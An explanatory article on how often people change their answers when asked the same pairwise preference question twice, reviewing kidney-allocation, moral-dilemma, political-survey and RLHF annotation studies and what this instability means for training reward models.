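# Test-retest instability in pairwise preference judgements and learning values from people

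## What does it mean to ask someone the same choice twice?

Test-retest instability in pairwise preference judgements is people's tendency to choose differently when they see the same two options on separate occasions. It matters because developers train AI systems on such choices and usually collect each one only once.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two patients should get the one available kidney. Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years, could work ten hours a week afterwards and is of normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, could work 30 hours a week and is overweight. The same participants answered this question up to twenty times over two weeks. About 63% of the answers favoured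 Patient A, but some people who chose A on one day chose B on another, even though nothing about either patient had changed.

A pairwise comparison shows a person two options and asks which they prefer or judge better. If the person chooses differently when asked again, it is unclear which answer a policy should follow. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who prioritizes equity between hospitals one day and the number of patients treated the next. A designer who asked only on the first day would record equity as the doctor's priority and not learn that it had changed.

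### Why AI developers collect comparisons

For most chatbot requests, nobody can write a formula that separates good answers from bad ones. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason for asking people instead, and adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check whether a story is engaging, an example from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a large public set of comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA.

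Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons to train a language model that can already follow instructions. Annotators, people paid to judge outputs, compare the model's answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes an early example of all these stages. About 40 contractors did the labelling. For the comparisons, they ranked four to nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

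To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score r, and the probability that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring option a 75% chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the option the annotator chose in each comparison. Boerstler and colleagues use the same formula for kidney patients, but they score each patient with a weighted sum of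 features such as years gained and years waited, with separate weights for each participant.

Bradley-Terry is a random utility model. In these models, each option's value to the chooser is the sum of a fixed part and a random part, and the random part is redrawn at every choice. The person picks the option with the higher total, so they can choose A today and B tomorrow even though the fixed parts have not changed.

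On this reading, a person who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that training on such a preference can be defensible. But they doubt that every changed answer reflects a weak preference, and settling that question requires separate evidence about why answers change.

The formula therefore allows for people changing their answers, but the data usually can't show whether they do. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used RLHF datasets, the same respondent rarely rates the same output again. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, for reasons of cost. Surveys of moral preferences have the same gap. Boerstler and colleagues report that AI ethics researchers almost always run them once per participant, and Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025),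 in *Moral Change or Noise?*, describe one-time elicitation as the standard approach to building morally aligned AI. The exceptions tend to be small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants came back after three days and judged earlier pairs again, providing 75 of the study's 1,047 judgements.

### Steady answers, correct answers and shared answers

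Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated on something that has not changed. It is a weaker property than accuracy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable and always wrong. Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same answers month after month, even though the developer who wrote the question meant something else.

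What counts as a correct answer is also less clear with preferences. An annotator's chosen output is only the better of the two, as Lambert stresses, and both may be factually wrong. So a retest of a pairwise comparison can show whether one recorded choice is a fair guide to what the same person would choose next time, but not that the person chose well.

AI developers normally report agreement between different people. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators judge each pair independently. Agreement was 0.89 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The figure is high partly because Wang and colleagues had first discarded outlying annotations and pairs with large disagreements. It compares annotators with each other, so it does not measure whether any of them would make the same choice twice. Shvets (2026),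 in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, makes the same complaint about annotation research in general: researchers who average disagreement away and those who treat it as information both compare different people at one point in time, and neither group asks how well one reader reproduces their own reading.

Annotators can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of AI responses were on a five-point scale. Their agreement with one another on overall similarity was poor, at 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet when the same annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. One point is a generous allowance on a five-point scale, but the annotators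 still differed from each other much more than from themselves. The opposite pattern is also possible, where annotators lean the same way overall but each wavers when asked again.

Psychologists' standard measure of reliability is poorly suited to repeated choices. The usual coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. According to *Assessing Test-Retest Reliability of Psychological Measures*, a review of the methods, the purpose of retesting a psychological instrument is to ensure that variation in measurements reflects replicable differences between people. If a kidney comparison is so lopsided that almost everyone picks the same patient every time, there is almost no such variation to measure, so the coefficient would be low or undefined even though every participant is consistent. Researchers who care about the individual's answer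 need to count changed answers directly.

### Two ways of counting

Boerstler and colleagues measure how consistently a person answers a repeated scenario, meaning a comparison that the same person sees more than once. Their measure, response stability, is the number of times the person chose their most frequent answer divided by the number of times they saw the scenario. Someone who picks Patient A in eight showings out of ten has a stability of 80%. With two options, stability can't fall below 50%, and 100% means that the answer never changed. Response instability is one minus response stability.

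Other studies report retest agreement, the share of cases in which a person answers the same question the same way twice. This differs from the probability s that a person gives their usual answer. If the two answers are independent, they match when both are the usual one, with probability s², or both are the unusual one, with probability (1 − s)². Retest agreement is therefore s² + (1 − s)². When s is 90%, retest agreement is 81% plus 1%, or 82%.

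| Chance of giving the usual answer | Retest agreement | Difference in Bradley-Terry scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | infinite |
| 95% | 90.5% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.2 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.4 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

A study that reports 90% stability and one that reports 82% agreement may have found the same thing. An agreement rate a can be converted to a stability s with the formula s = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

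The conversion between stability and agreement is exact for one person and one question, but approximate for a group's averages. If half of a group always gives the same answer and the other half gives the usual answer 80% of the time, average stability is 90%, which converts to 82% agreement. The actual average agreement is 84%, because agreement in the steady half is 18 points above 82%, while agreement in the other half is only 14 points below it.

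The same arithmetic applies to agreement between people. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They would also have agreed about 73% of the time if they had all had identical leanings and each had picked the favoured output 84% of the time. With only one answer per person per question, there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement came from differences of taste and how much from each person's own inconsistency.

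Response stability has a further quirk, which matters whenever the number of showings is small. The researcher finds out which answer is the usual one from the very answers being scored, and this flatters the participant. Consider someone who decides every comparison by tossing a coin. Over two showings the tosses match half the time, for a score of 100%, and differ half the time, for a score of 50%. The average is 75%, from a person with no preference at all. For an even number of showings n, the coin-flipper's average score is

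1/2 + C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1)

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to pick half of the n showings. This comes to about 66% over six showings, 62% over ten and 59% over twenty. Those are realistic numbers. A participant who finished every session saw each repeated scenario ten times in Boerstler and colleagues' first study and twenty times in their second, while the participants whom Keswani and colleagues analysed saw each one between six and ten times.

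The bottom of the scale is therefore well above 50%, and someone who scores 65% over ten showings may have no leaning. Someone with a slight leaning, who picks A 60% of the time, would average 65% over ten showings, against 62% for a coin-flipper, and no study could tell the two apart on one scenario. The distortion shrinks quickly as the leaning gets stronger. Someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time averages 91% over two showings and 90% over six. Retest agreement does not have this problem, because any two coin tosses match half the time, so a coin-flipper averages 50% however many showings there are.

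### Hiding the repeat

This arithmetic assumes that each answer is independent of the last. But a participant who recognises a scenario may simply repeat the earlier choice, whether to save effort or to appear consistent. Strokengine's *Test-retest reliability*, a glossary entry written for stroke rehabilitation, warns that practice effects of this general sort can inflate an estimate of reliability. The inflation can be large. Suppose the coin-flipper remembers and copies the previous answer half the time, and tosses the coin otherwise. Two successive answers then match 75% of the time, and a researcher who applied the conversion formula would estimate this person's stability at 85%.

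Researchers therefore try to disguise the repeats. Boerstler and colleagues mixed six repeated scenarios into sessions of 60 comparisons, most of which they generated at random. Between showings, they randomly swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the features. They scored each choice by the patient's features rather than position, so "Patient A" remained the same patient on either side of the screen. Keswani and colleagues shuffled in the same way, with the stated aim of preventing participants from remembering the scenarios.

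Swapping sides also exposes people who are not really choosing. A participant who always clicks on the left would look perfectly stable if the layout never changed, but scores no better than a coin-flipper once the sides change at random. However, shuffling the layout can itself change answers. Someone who reads the top line first may weigh years of life heavily in one showing and years of waiting in the next, and any resulting change of answer counts as instability. The studies therefore measure how steady people are across both time and layout, without separating the two.

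The remaining way to keep participants from answering from memory is to wait longer before repeating a choice. But if the thing being measured fluctuates in the meantime, a retest can make a sound instrument look unreliable, as the Strokengine entry also cautions. Both kidney studies ran for up to two weeks, which is probably long enough to forget one pair of patients among several hundred, but may also have been long enough for some participants to change their minds about which patients should come first.

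## How often do people change their answer?

People almost never change their answer to an easy comparison, but on comparisons that divide people, the same person's two answers typically differ between a sixth and a quarter of the time. These figures come from research on kidney allocation, moral dilemmas and political surveys, where a few researchers have repeated questions on purpose.

### Choosing between kidney patients

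Boerstler and colleagues ran their two kidney experiments on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. A participant who finished all ten sessions gave 600 answers. In the first experiment, each patient had four features: decades of life gained, child dependents, daily drinks before diagnosis and past serious crimes. The second experiment used the five features described earlier, including years gained and weight.

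Boerstler and colleagues designed three of their six repeated scenarios to be easy and three to be divisive. In one easy scenario, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and be able to work 30 hours a week, while the second was morbidly obese, would gain ten years and would be unable to work. In a divisive one, the first patient had a dependent and had waited longer, but the second would gain twice as many years and work twice as many hours. A scenario counted as controversial if fewer than 75% of all answers favoured the same patient. All three divisive scenarios in the second experiment met that test, but only one in the first did.

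Boerstler and colleagues screened their data fairly strictly. Each session contained two attention checks, in which one patient would lose years of life by having the transplant, and they excluded every session in which a participant failed one. They also excluded anyone with fewer than 300 answers. That left 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first experiment and 52 of 82 for the second. In the second experiment, participants also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window. They went back to change it in fewer than 2% of showings, so misclicks probably explain little of the instability.

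| Repeated scenario | Answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, three easy scenarios | 99% or more | about 99% |
| First experiment, divisive | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| First experiment, divisive | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| First experiment, divisive | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Second experiment, three easy scenarios | 99% or more | 99.0–99.6% |
| Second experiment, divisive | 71.9% | 87.9% |
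| Second experiment, divisive | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second experiment, divisive | 52.9% | 86.4% |

On the four scenarios that met the test of controversy, then, response instability was between 10% and 14%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%, but no scenario in its tables reaches 18%.)

In the last row of the table, the answers split almost evenly between the two patients, yet the average participant gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. If everyone had flipped a coin, that average would have been about 60%. Most of the split therefore came from different people fairly consistently choosing different patients.

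The 86% average combines people who never changed their answer to a given scenario with people who changed it often. Participants in the second experiment saw each repeated scenario about 18 times on average. If all 52 had been equally steady, only three or four of them would have given the same answer every time. Between 15 and 23 people did so on each of the controversial scenarios, while three or four scored below 60%, about what random answers would produce. (These counts are slightly off, because the paper's totals for each scenario come to 55 people rather than 52.) Only five people were perfectly steady on all six repeated scenarios, so nearly everyone wavered on at least one, though not all on the same ones.

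### A larger study, and the people who left it

Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with many more participants, recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. They asked each participant to complete five sessions. They described each patient by eight features, the ones from the earlier experiments plus the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session.

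These scenarios differed in how evenly the features were divided between the patients. In the two most lopsided, one patient had the advantage on seven features and the other on one. For example, Patient A would gain 15 years of life and Patient B ten, but Patient B had more dependents, a longer wait, no criminal record and the advantage on every other feature. In the two most balanced scenarios, each patient had the advantage on four features. Average response instability ranged from about 6 to 20%, and participants changed their answers less often on the two lopsided scenarios than on the other four.

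Of the 1,410 people who started the study, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of these gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The reported instability describes only the 404, or 29% of those who started.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, explain that if the people who stay in a study answer more consistently than those who leave, the measured instability will be too low. That seems the more likely bias here, since someone who gives up after one session probably wasn't weighing eight features very carefully, but this is a guess. Participants who left after one session had still seen every repeated scenario twice, so the guess could be tested by comparing their consistency within that session with everyone else's. Keswani and colleagues, however, present results only for the people who stayed.

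The 6–20% range is probably too low an estimate of how often the general public change their answers. A screened group may be the better comparison for a developer who also drops careless annotators.

### Sacrificing one to save five

Moral psychologists have more often studied sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of another. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards a sixth. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave the same participants six such dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. They changed the characters' names between the first two rounds to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of the 461 people they recruited, 288 completed two rounds and passed the attention checks, and 241 completed all three rounds.

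Participants rated the proposed sacrifice on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle, so the closest equivalent to changing a pairwise choice is crossing the midpoint. Between the first and second rounds, an average of 14% of participants crossed it, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The average reversal covered 3.6 points out of a possible six, which is more than a move from "slightly for" to "slightly against". About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. Between the second and third rounds, 12% crossed it.

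The same ratings had a test-retest correlation of 0.66 between the first two rounds, a little below the 0.70 that psychologists conventionally treat as adequate. On a typical dilemma, 49% of the participants had changed their rating and one in seven had switched sides, which may not be obvious from the correlation alone.

As in the kidney experiments, the changes were spread widely among participants. Over the first two rounds, 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six judgements, but only about 5% reversed three or more. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on any given dilemma, we would expect about 59% to reverse at least once and 4% three or more times. The observed figures are close to these, so a small group of erratic participants can't account for the result.

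### Political surveys

By far the largest body of evidence comes from conjoint surveys in political science, which use essentially the same design as the kidney experiment. Researchers show a respondent two profiles side by side, such as two election candidates or two proposed housing developments, and ask which one they prefer. Each profile is a list of attributes, which a computer fills in at random.

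Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, ran 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents. They collected new data for eight published conjoint studies, on subjects including immigration, climate agreements and candidates for office. Each respondent made five choices and then saw the first pair again with the two profiles' positions swapped. Across the eight studies, between 73% and 81% of respondents chose the same profile both times, with an average of 77%.

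The respondents had already passed an attention check, and they gave their two answers only moments apart. Nobody in the 13 surveys reported noticing the repeated question. Clayton and colleagues describe the typical result, about 75% agreement, as halfway between coin tossing and perfect reliability, and say it fits findings in other fields.

Jenke and King used much the same method in 53 surveys over three years and found that an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer. They also examined a 1948 survey in Elmira, New York, one of the earliest to interview the same people repeatedly. Somewhere between 11% and 33% of people changed the vote they reported from one interview to another a month later. The range is wide because Jenke and King made no assumption about how people who missed an interview would have answered. Its midpoint is 22%, almost the same as the average in the modern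 surveys, but this may be partly luck because the Elmira question was simpler and a month of campaigning gives voters real reasons to change their minds.

Some respondents to online surveys may be AI programs, a problem the Elmira interviewers didn't have. To test for this, Jenke and King used Claude to simulate 1,500 respondents with the same demographic profile as their human ones. The simulated respondents changed their answers much less often than the human sample. Heavy contamination by bots would therefore have lowered the measured instability, and the true human rate would be higher.

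People change their answers less often when the question is simple. Clayton and colleagues asked one group of respondents to choose between candidates and to answer ordinary questions about their party and their views on two policies, then asked them everything again about a week later. Respondents gave the same answer 79.5% of the time when choosing between candidates, and between 86.7% and 97.4% of the time on the ordinary questions. In an experiment by Jenke and King, almost nobody changed their answer when asked their gender, while 53% changed their position on a seven-point scale about environmental regulation. The 53% isn't comparable with the other figures, because a seven-point scale offers many more ways to give a different answer.

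Consistency also depends on who is answering. In a supplement to their paper, Clayton and colleagues report a survey in which attentive respondents made the same choices a week later 81% of the time, compared with 69% for inattentive respondents. This gives some support to the suspicion that the kidney studies, which lost many participants, understate how often people in general change their answers.

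In another of their surveys, respondents chose between a Democrat and a Republican who differed only in party and tax policy, and 21% chose differently a week later. This is harder to explain, given that participants changed their answers about 1% of the time on the easy kidney scenarios. Part of the gap may come from the participants, since Boerstler and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 98% on previous Prolific work, and then dropped those who did less than half the task. The political survey also had only 100 respondents, and choosing between two politicians may not be easy for someone who dislikes both.

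Despite this instability, conjoint surveys produce dependable results. When Clayton and colleagues compared their new data with the eight original studies, the estimated effects of the attributes had a median correlation of 0.9 with the published ones. Individual changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in a large group. A researcher who looks only at group results could therefore repeat a survey and get nearly the same findings without learning that a quarter of the respondents would have answered differently a few minutes later.

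### Putting the results on one scale

The kidney studies report response stability, while the political surveys report retest agreement. If everyone is equally steady, 86% stability converts to 76% agreement, which is almost exactly the typical conjoint result.

The match is less close once differences between people come in. For one person with stability s, agreement can be written as 1/2 + 2(s − 1/2)². For a group whose stability has mean m and variance v, average agreement is therefore

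1/2 + 2(m − 1/2)² + 2v

The last term is the extra agreement that comes from differences between people. In Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, the least steady scenario had a mean stability of 0.858 and a standard deviation of 0.141, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.256 + 0.040, or about 80%. This is slightly too high because the formula counts each answer as matching itself. Each person saw the scenario about 18 times, and removing the self-matches lowers the figure to 78%.

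The table below applies the same calculation to the other kidney scenarios in that study. Keswani and colleagues report a range of averages, so for their results the table uses the simpler conversion that assumes equal steadiness.

| Study | What people judged | Time between answers | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues | Easy kidney scenarios | Up to two weeks | 98–99% |
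| Boerstler and colleagues | Controversial kidney scenarios | Up to two weeks | 78–84% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney scenarios, lopsided to balanced | Same session to about eight days | roughly 68–89% |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Sacrificial dilemmas, first two rounds | Six to eight days | 86%, or 75% if moves onto or off the midpoint count as changes |
| Clayton and colleagues | Eight conjoint studies | Moments | 73–81% |
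| Clayton and colleagues | Choices between candidates | About a week | 79.5% |
| Clayton and colleagues | Ordinary survey questions | About a week | 87–97% |
| Jenke and King | 53 surveys, mostly conjoint | Moments | 77% on average |
| Jenke and King | Vote choice in 1948 | A month | 67–89% |

Excluding the easy questions, most of these agreement rates fall between about 70% and 85%, a fairly narrow range for topics as varied as transplant patients, trolleys and housing developments. An agreement rate of 75%, near the middle of that range, corresponds to a stability of about 85%, which means a person gives their less usual answer roughly one time in seven.

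Each of these numbers depends on which questions the researchers repeated, so none is a general rate of human inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues picked their scenarios by hand. Average stability across the six in their second experiment was 93%, but a different mix of easy and divisive scenarios could have raised or lowered that figure. The eight conjoint replications repeated a randomly generated pair, so their 77% estimates how often people would give the same answer again across the whole range of pairs that such a survey produces.

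### Does waiting longer make it worse?

If each answer is a new random draw around a fixed preference, as in a random utility model, agreement between a person's first and second answers should be the same after five minutes as after five weeks. If the preference drifts, agreement should fall as the time between answers grows.

Across studies, agreement is not much lower when the gap between answers is longer. In the conjoint replications, where the gap was a few moments, agreement was between 73% and 81%. In four other surveys in Clayton and colleagues' supplement, where the gap was a week, it was between 69% and 79%. Average agreement was a little lower in the surveys with a week's gap, but they used different questions and respondents.

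Clayton and colleagues ran a better test by repeating the same questions after both a short and a long gap. Volunteers from a Harvard survey panel chose between proposed housing developments, seeing eight pairs twice in one sitting and again two weeks later. Agreement was 88% within the first sitting and 79% after two weeks. Waiting made a difference, but 12 of the 21 percentage points of disagreement were already there on the first day.

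The first figure comes from 885 people and the second from 361, because most of the volunteers didn't come back. If those who returned were more consistent than the rest, the true decline was larger than nine points. Memory could also have raised agreement within the first sitting. No respondent reported recognising a pair, but an earlier choice can influence people without their noticing.

The other studies also show signs of modest drift. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each of a person's sessions, the models tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

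Changes of layout could also produce some of the disagreement within a single sitting, but swapping the profiles' sides can't be the main reason people change their answers. In three surveys, Clayton and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to see the profiles either swapped or in their original positions. Agreement was between 83% and 89%, and differed little between the two arrangements. The experiment didn't test the order in which the attributes appeared.

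Jenke and King try to rule out both memory and real changes of mind by asking a complicated question twice in the same survey, with several similar questions in between. Respondents lose track of the original question, but they learn nothing new and have almost no time to reconsider. Even so, 23% of them change their answers.

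## How steady are people's judgements of AI-written answers?

People seem to be about as unsteady when they compare AI-written answers as when they choose between election candidates, but the only direct test is very small. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from studies that found accidental repeats in old data, asked people to judge the same answers in a new format, or repeated questions that weren't about preferences.

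### Ten people and 75 comparisons

The direct test is the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Participants in the main study supplied a profile of themselves and questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. For each question, an AI model wrote one answer with access to the profile and one without. One participant asked when to set aside time to finish a presentation. Both answers recommended two blocks of focused work that day, but the answer based on the profile put the first block at noon, because the profile listed noon as the participant's most productive time. The participant thought the answer written without the profile was much better.

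Participants could call either answer much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same. Ten of them came back three days later and judged pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

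A sample of 75 comparisons leaves a wide margin of error. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 78%. But each person contributed seven or eight on average, so one or two erratic people could have pulled the figure down. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 among each person's results would widen the interval to roughly 54–80%. That range includes both the 77% average from the conjoint surveys and a rate barely better than chance.

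The gap in steadiness between strong and slight preferences is uncertain too. If both were equally steady, a gap of 15 points or more would still occur by chance about one time in six. The scoring may also have widened the gap. A one-step shift towards the middle of the scale turns "slightly better" into "about the same", which counts as a change, but turns "much better" into "slightly better", which doesn't. The researchers nonetheless used only the strong preferences to build and test their predictive model, setting aside 382 of the 673 preferences collected.

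### How much depends on ties

None of the 75 first judgements was a tie, although ties made up 18% of judgements in the main study. The retest therefore left out pairs on which people initially had no preference, and second answers may well be hardest to predict for those pairs. Participants could still answer "about the same" the second time, and the researchers counted this as a change. They don't report how many of the 24 changes were ties and how many were reversals. If participants used the tie option as often as in the main study, 13 or 14 of the changes were ties. Agreement would then be about 83% among the comparisons where people picked a side both times.

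Ties matter just as much in Dsouza and Kovatchev's *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025). They took 720 pairs of AI-written answers from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and had 33 annotators from a graduate computing course judge them in two ways. In one task, annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and picked the better one, or neither. Each annotator did both tasks on the same material, at different times and in a different order.

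An annotator's choice matched the preference implied by their own scores in 60% of cases. In another 28%, one of the two judgements was a tie. In the remaining 12%, the scores favoured one answer and the choice favoured the other. By comparison, when two different people chose between the same answers, their choices contradicted each other 19% of the time.

The format changed along with the date, so this is not a pure retest. People may notice different features of an answer when they score it on its own than when they compare it with another, and Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two tasks measure somewhat different things. A five-point scale also produces extra ties, since two answers of slightly different quality can both deserve a 4. Asking the same question twice would probably have produced more than 60% agreement.

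Many training datasets don't let annotators declare a tie. If everyone who saw no difference had to pick one answer and chose at random, half of that 28% would become contradictions, and so would half of the cases where both judgements were ties. Agreement would be 74% or a little lower, close to the typical conjoint result. This estimate is rough, because people who call two answers equal may still lean towards one of them.

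*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* is the apparent counterexample to these findings, since no annotator's rating moved by more than one point when they saw a pair again. Eight annotators each saw three pairs twice and rated how similar the answers were overall, in meaning and in form, giving 24 repeats for each kind of rating. The repeats came after at least 12 other items in the same round, so people were usually judging again within minutes. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 19 for meaning and 18 for form.

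The table shows how much the results depend on the counting rule. A strict count requires the same verdict both times. A lenient count also accepts a change to or from a tie, or a change of one point on the similarity scale. The last row shows how much ties can affect the result. It comes from *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares two different people's judgements of AI-generated research ideas.

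| Study | Whose judgements | Strict count | Lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same person, three days apart | 68% | not reported |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Same person, two formats | 60% | 88% |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Same person, same round | 67–79% | 100% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Two people | 44% | 90% |

On a strict count, the similarity ratings were no steadier than many of the preferences. On the lenient count, none of the 24 repeat ratings moved by more than a point, whereas two different annotators came within a point of each other only about 80% of the time. But with only 24 repeats, the true rate of larger changes could still be as high as 12%. Similarity also differs from preference because swapping the two answers doesn't change how alike they are, and nobody has to decide which qualities matter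 most.

### Accidental repeats in older datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unplanned repeats, in which the same person had rated nearly identical material twice. They first searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale, using a program that measures how similar two sentences are. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was 240 of 673 (36%).

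Some annotators scored the same answer very differently when they saw it again. One saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the person had no real opinion about the greeting. Another annotator gave 89 and then 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, a container that hobbyists hide for others to find.

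But neither percentage is a retest rate. In 71 of the 136 PRISM cases, the person had scored two different replies and could reasonably prefer one to the other. In the other 65, the person had scored the same reply twice, but only 44 of those replies came from the same model both times. To calculate a rate from these 44 exact repeats, we would also need to know how many exact repeats received similar scores, which the paper doesn't report.

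A further check in the same paper gives a much higher figure for PRISM, with scores differing by at least 15 points in 55% of about 44,000 similar pairs. This figure can't describe the same set of cases. The larger set most likely matches prompts alone and so includes many different replies to the same prompt. If so, the 55% mostly reflects differences between chatbots.

Accidental repeats are also unrepresentative. A chatbot is most likely to repeat a reply exactly when the exchange is short and routine, and 18 of the 44 cases involved greetings, thanks or similar pleasantries, which are the exchanges people care about least. The matching also left out the earlier part of the conversation, which might have made a stock reply more or less welcome.

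The PluriHarms figure is even further from a retest of AI-written answers, because people rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt and had no AI-written answer to judge. All 673 cases come from 100 people and only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other, so an annotator who scored them differently was right to do so.

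They regarded the remaining three pairs as the same request in different words. For these pairs, 29% of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One pair asked how a security researcher would take apart an app to find its weaknesses. The average harm score was 48 for one wording and 49 for the other, yet 22% of annotators gave scores that differed by more than 30 points. As in the conjoint surveys, individual changes cancelled out in the group average.

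Another pair asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one annotator scored the two versions 100 and 0. The average scores also differed, at 80 and 65. Annotators as a group evidently found one wording more alarming, perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms. Some of the individual differences on this pair are therefore responses to the wording, and might not appear if the same person read the same prompt twice.

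### Labelling AI-written dialogues a second time

In the largest planned repeat with AI-written text, people classified the text rather than choosing between versions. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 annotators read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. The annotators identified which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the speaker used. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks labelling about 174 others, and then labelled the original 30 again from scratch.

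On average, annotators kept 65% of their original labels. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, which was higher than their agreement with one another (about 0.32) but still low. They kept the "flattery" label 75% of the time, but the vaguer "liking" label only 41% of the time. The total number of labels hardly changed, falling from 1,821 to 1,816, so anyone who checked only the totals would have missed these changes.

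Some of this was probably learning rather than error. Annotators grew more confident and often replaced a broad label with a more specific one. When Markiewicz and colleagues gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples, it did slightly better on the other dialogues with the later labels than with the earlier ones. The psychologists and communication experts agreed with their own earlier labels more than the other annotators did (0.51 against 0.39), but also showed clearer signs of improvement.

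Unfamiliarity with the task can't fully explain why people change their labels, though. Shvets had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name the function of each, using categories the expert had devised. The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months, and put the boundaries in much the same places each time (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but often named the segments differently (kappa 0.17 to 0.29). This shows that expertise doesn't guarantee a steady interpretation, but one person's reading of ancient texts is weak evidence of how often people change their minds about chatbot answers.

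### Do people notice when someone switches their choice?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators keep track of what they have chosen. Fifty participants from Prolific each read 20 pairs of answers from the Anthropic dataset and picked the better answer in each. For ten of the pairs, a new page then asked the participant to explain the choice. Six of these pages displayed the answer the participant had chosen. On the other four, Wu secretly displayed the rejected answer under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice.

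Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 switches, or 91% (95% confidence interval 86–94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 did not object to any of their four switches. In one example, a participant was comparing answers about why people call Lucifer the "morning star" and picked the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer himself as a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

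Psychologists call this choice blindness. They first demonstrated it with photographs of faces, and people noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Wu's experiment extends the finding to a task much like real RLHF annotation.

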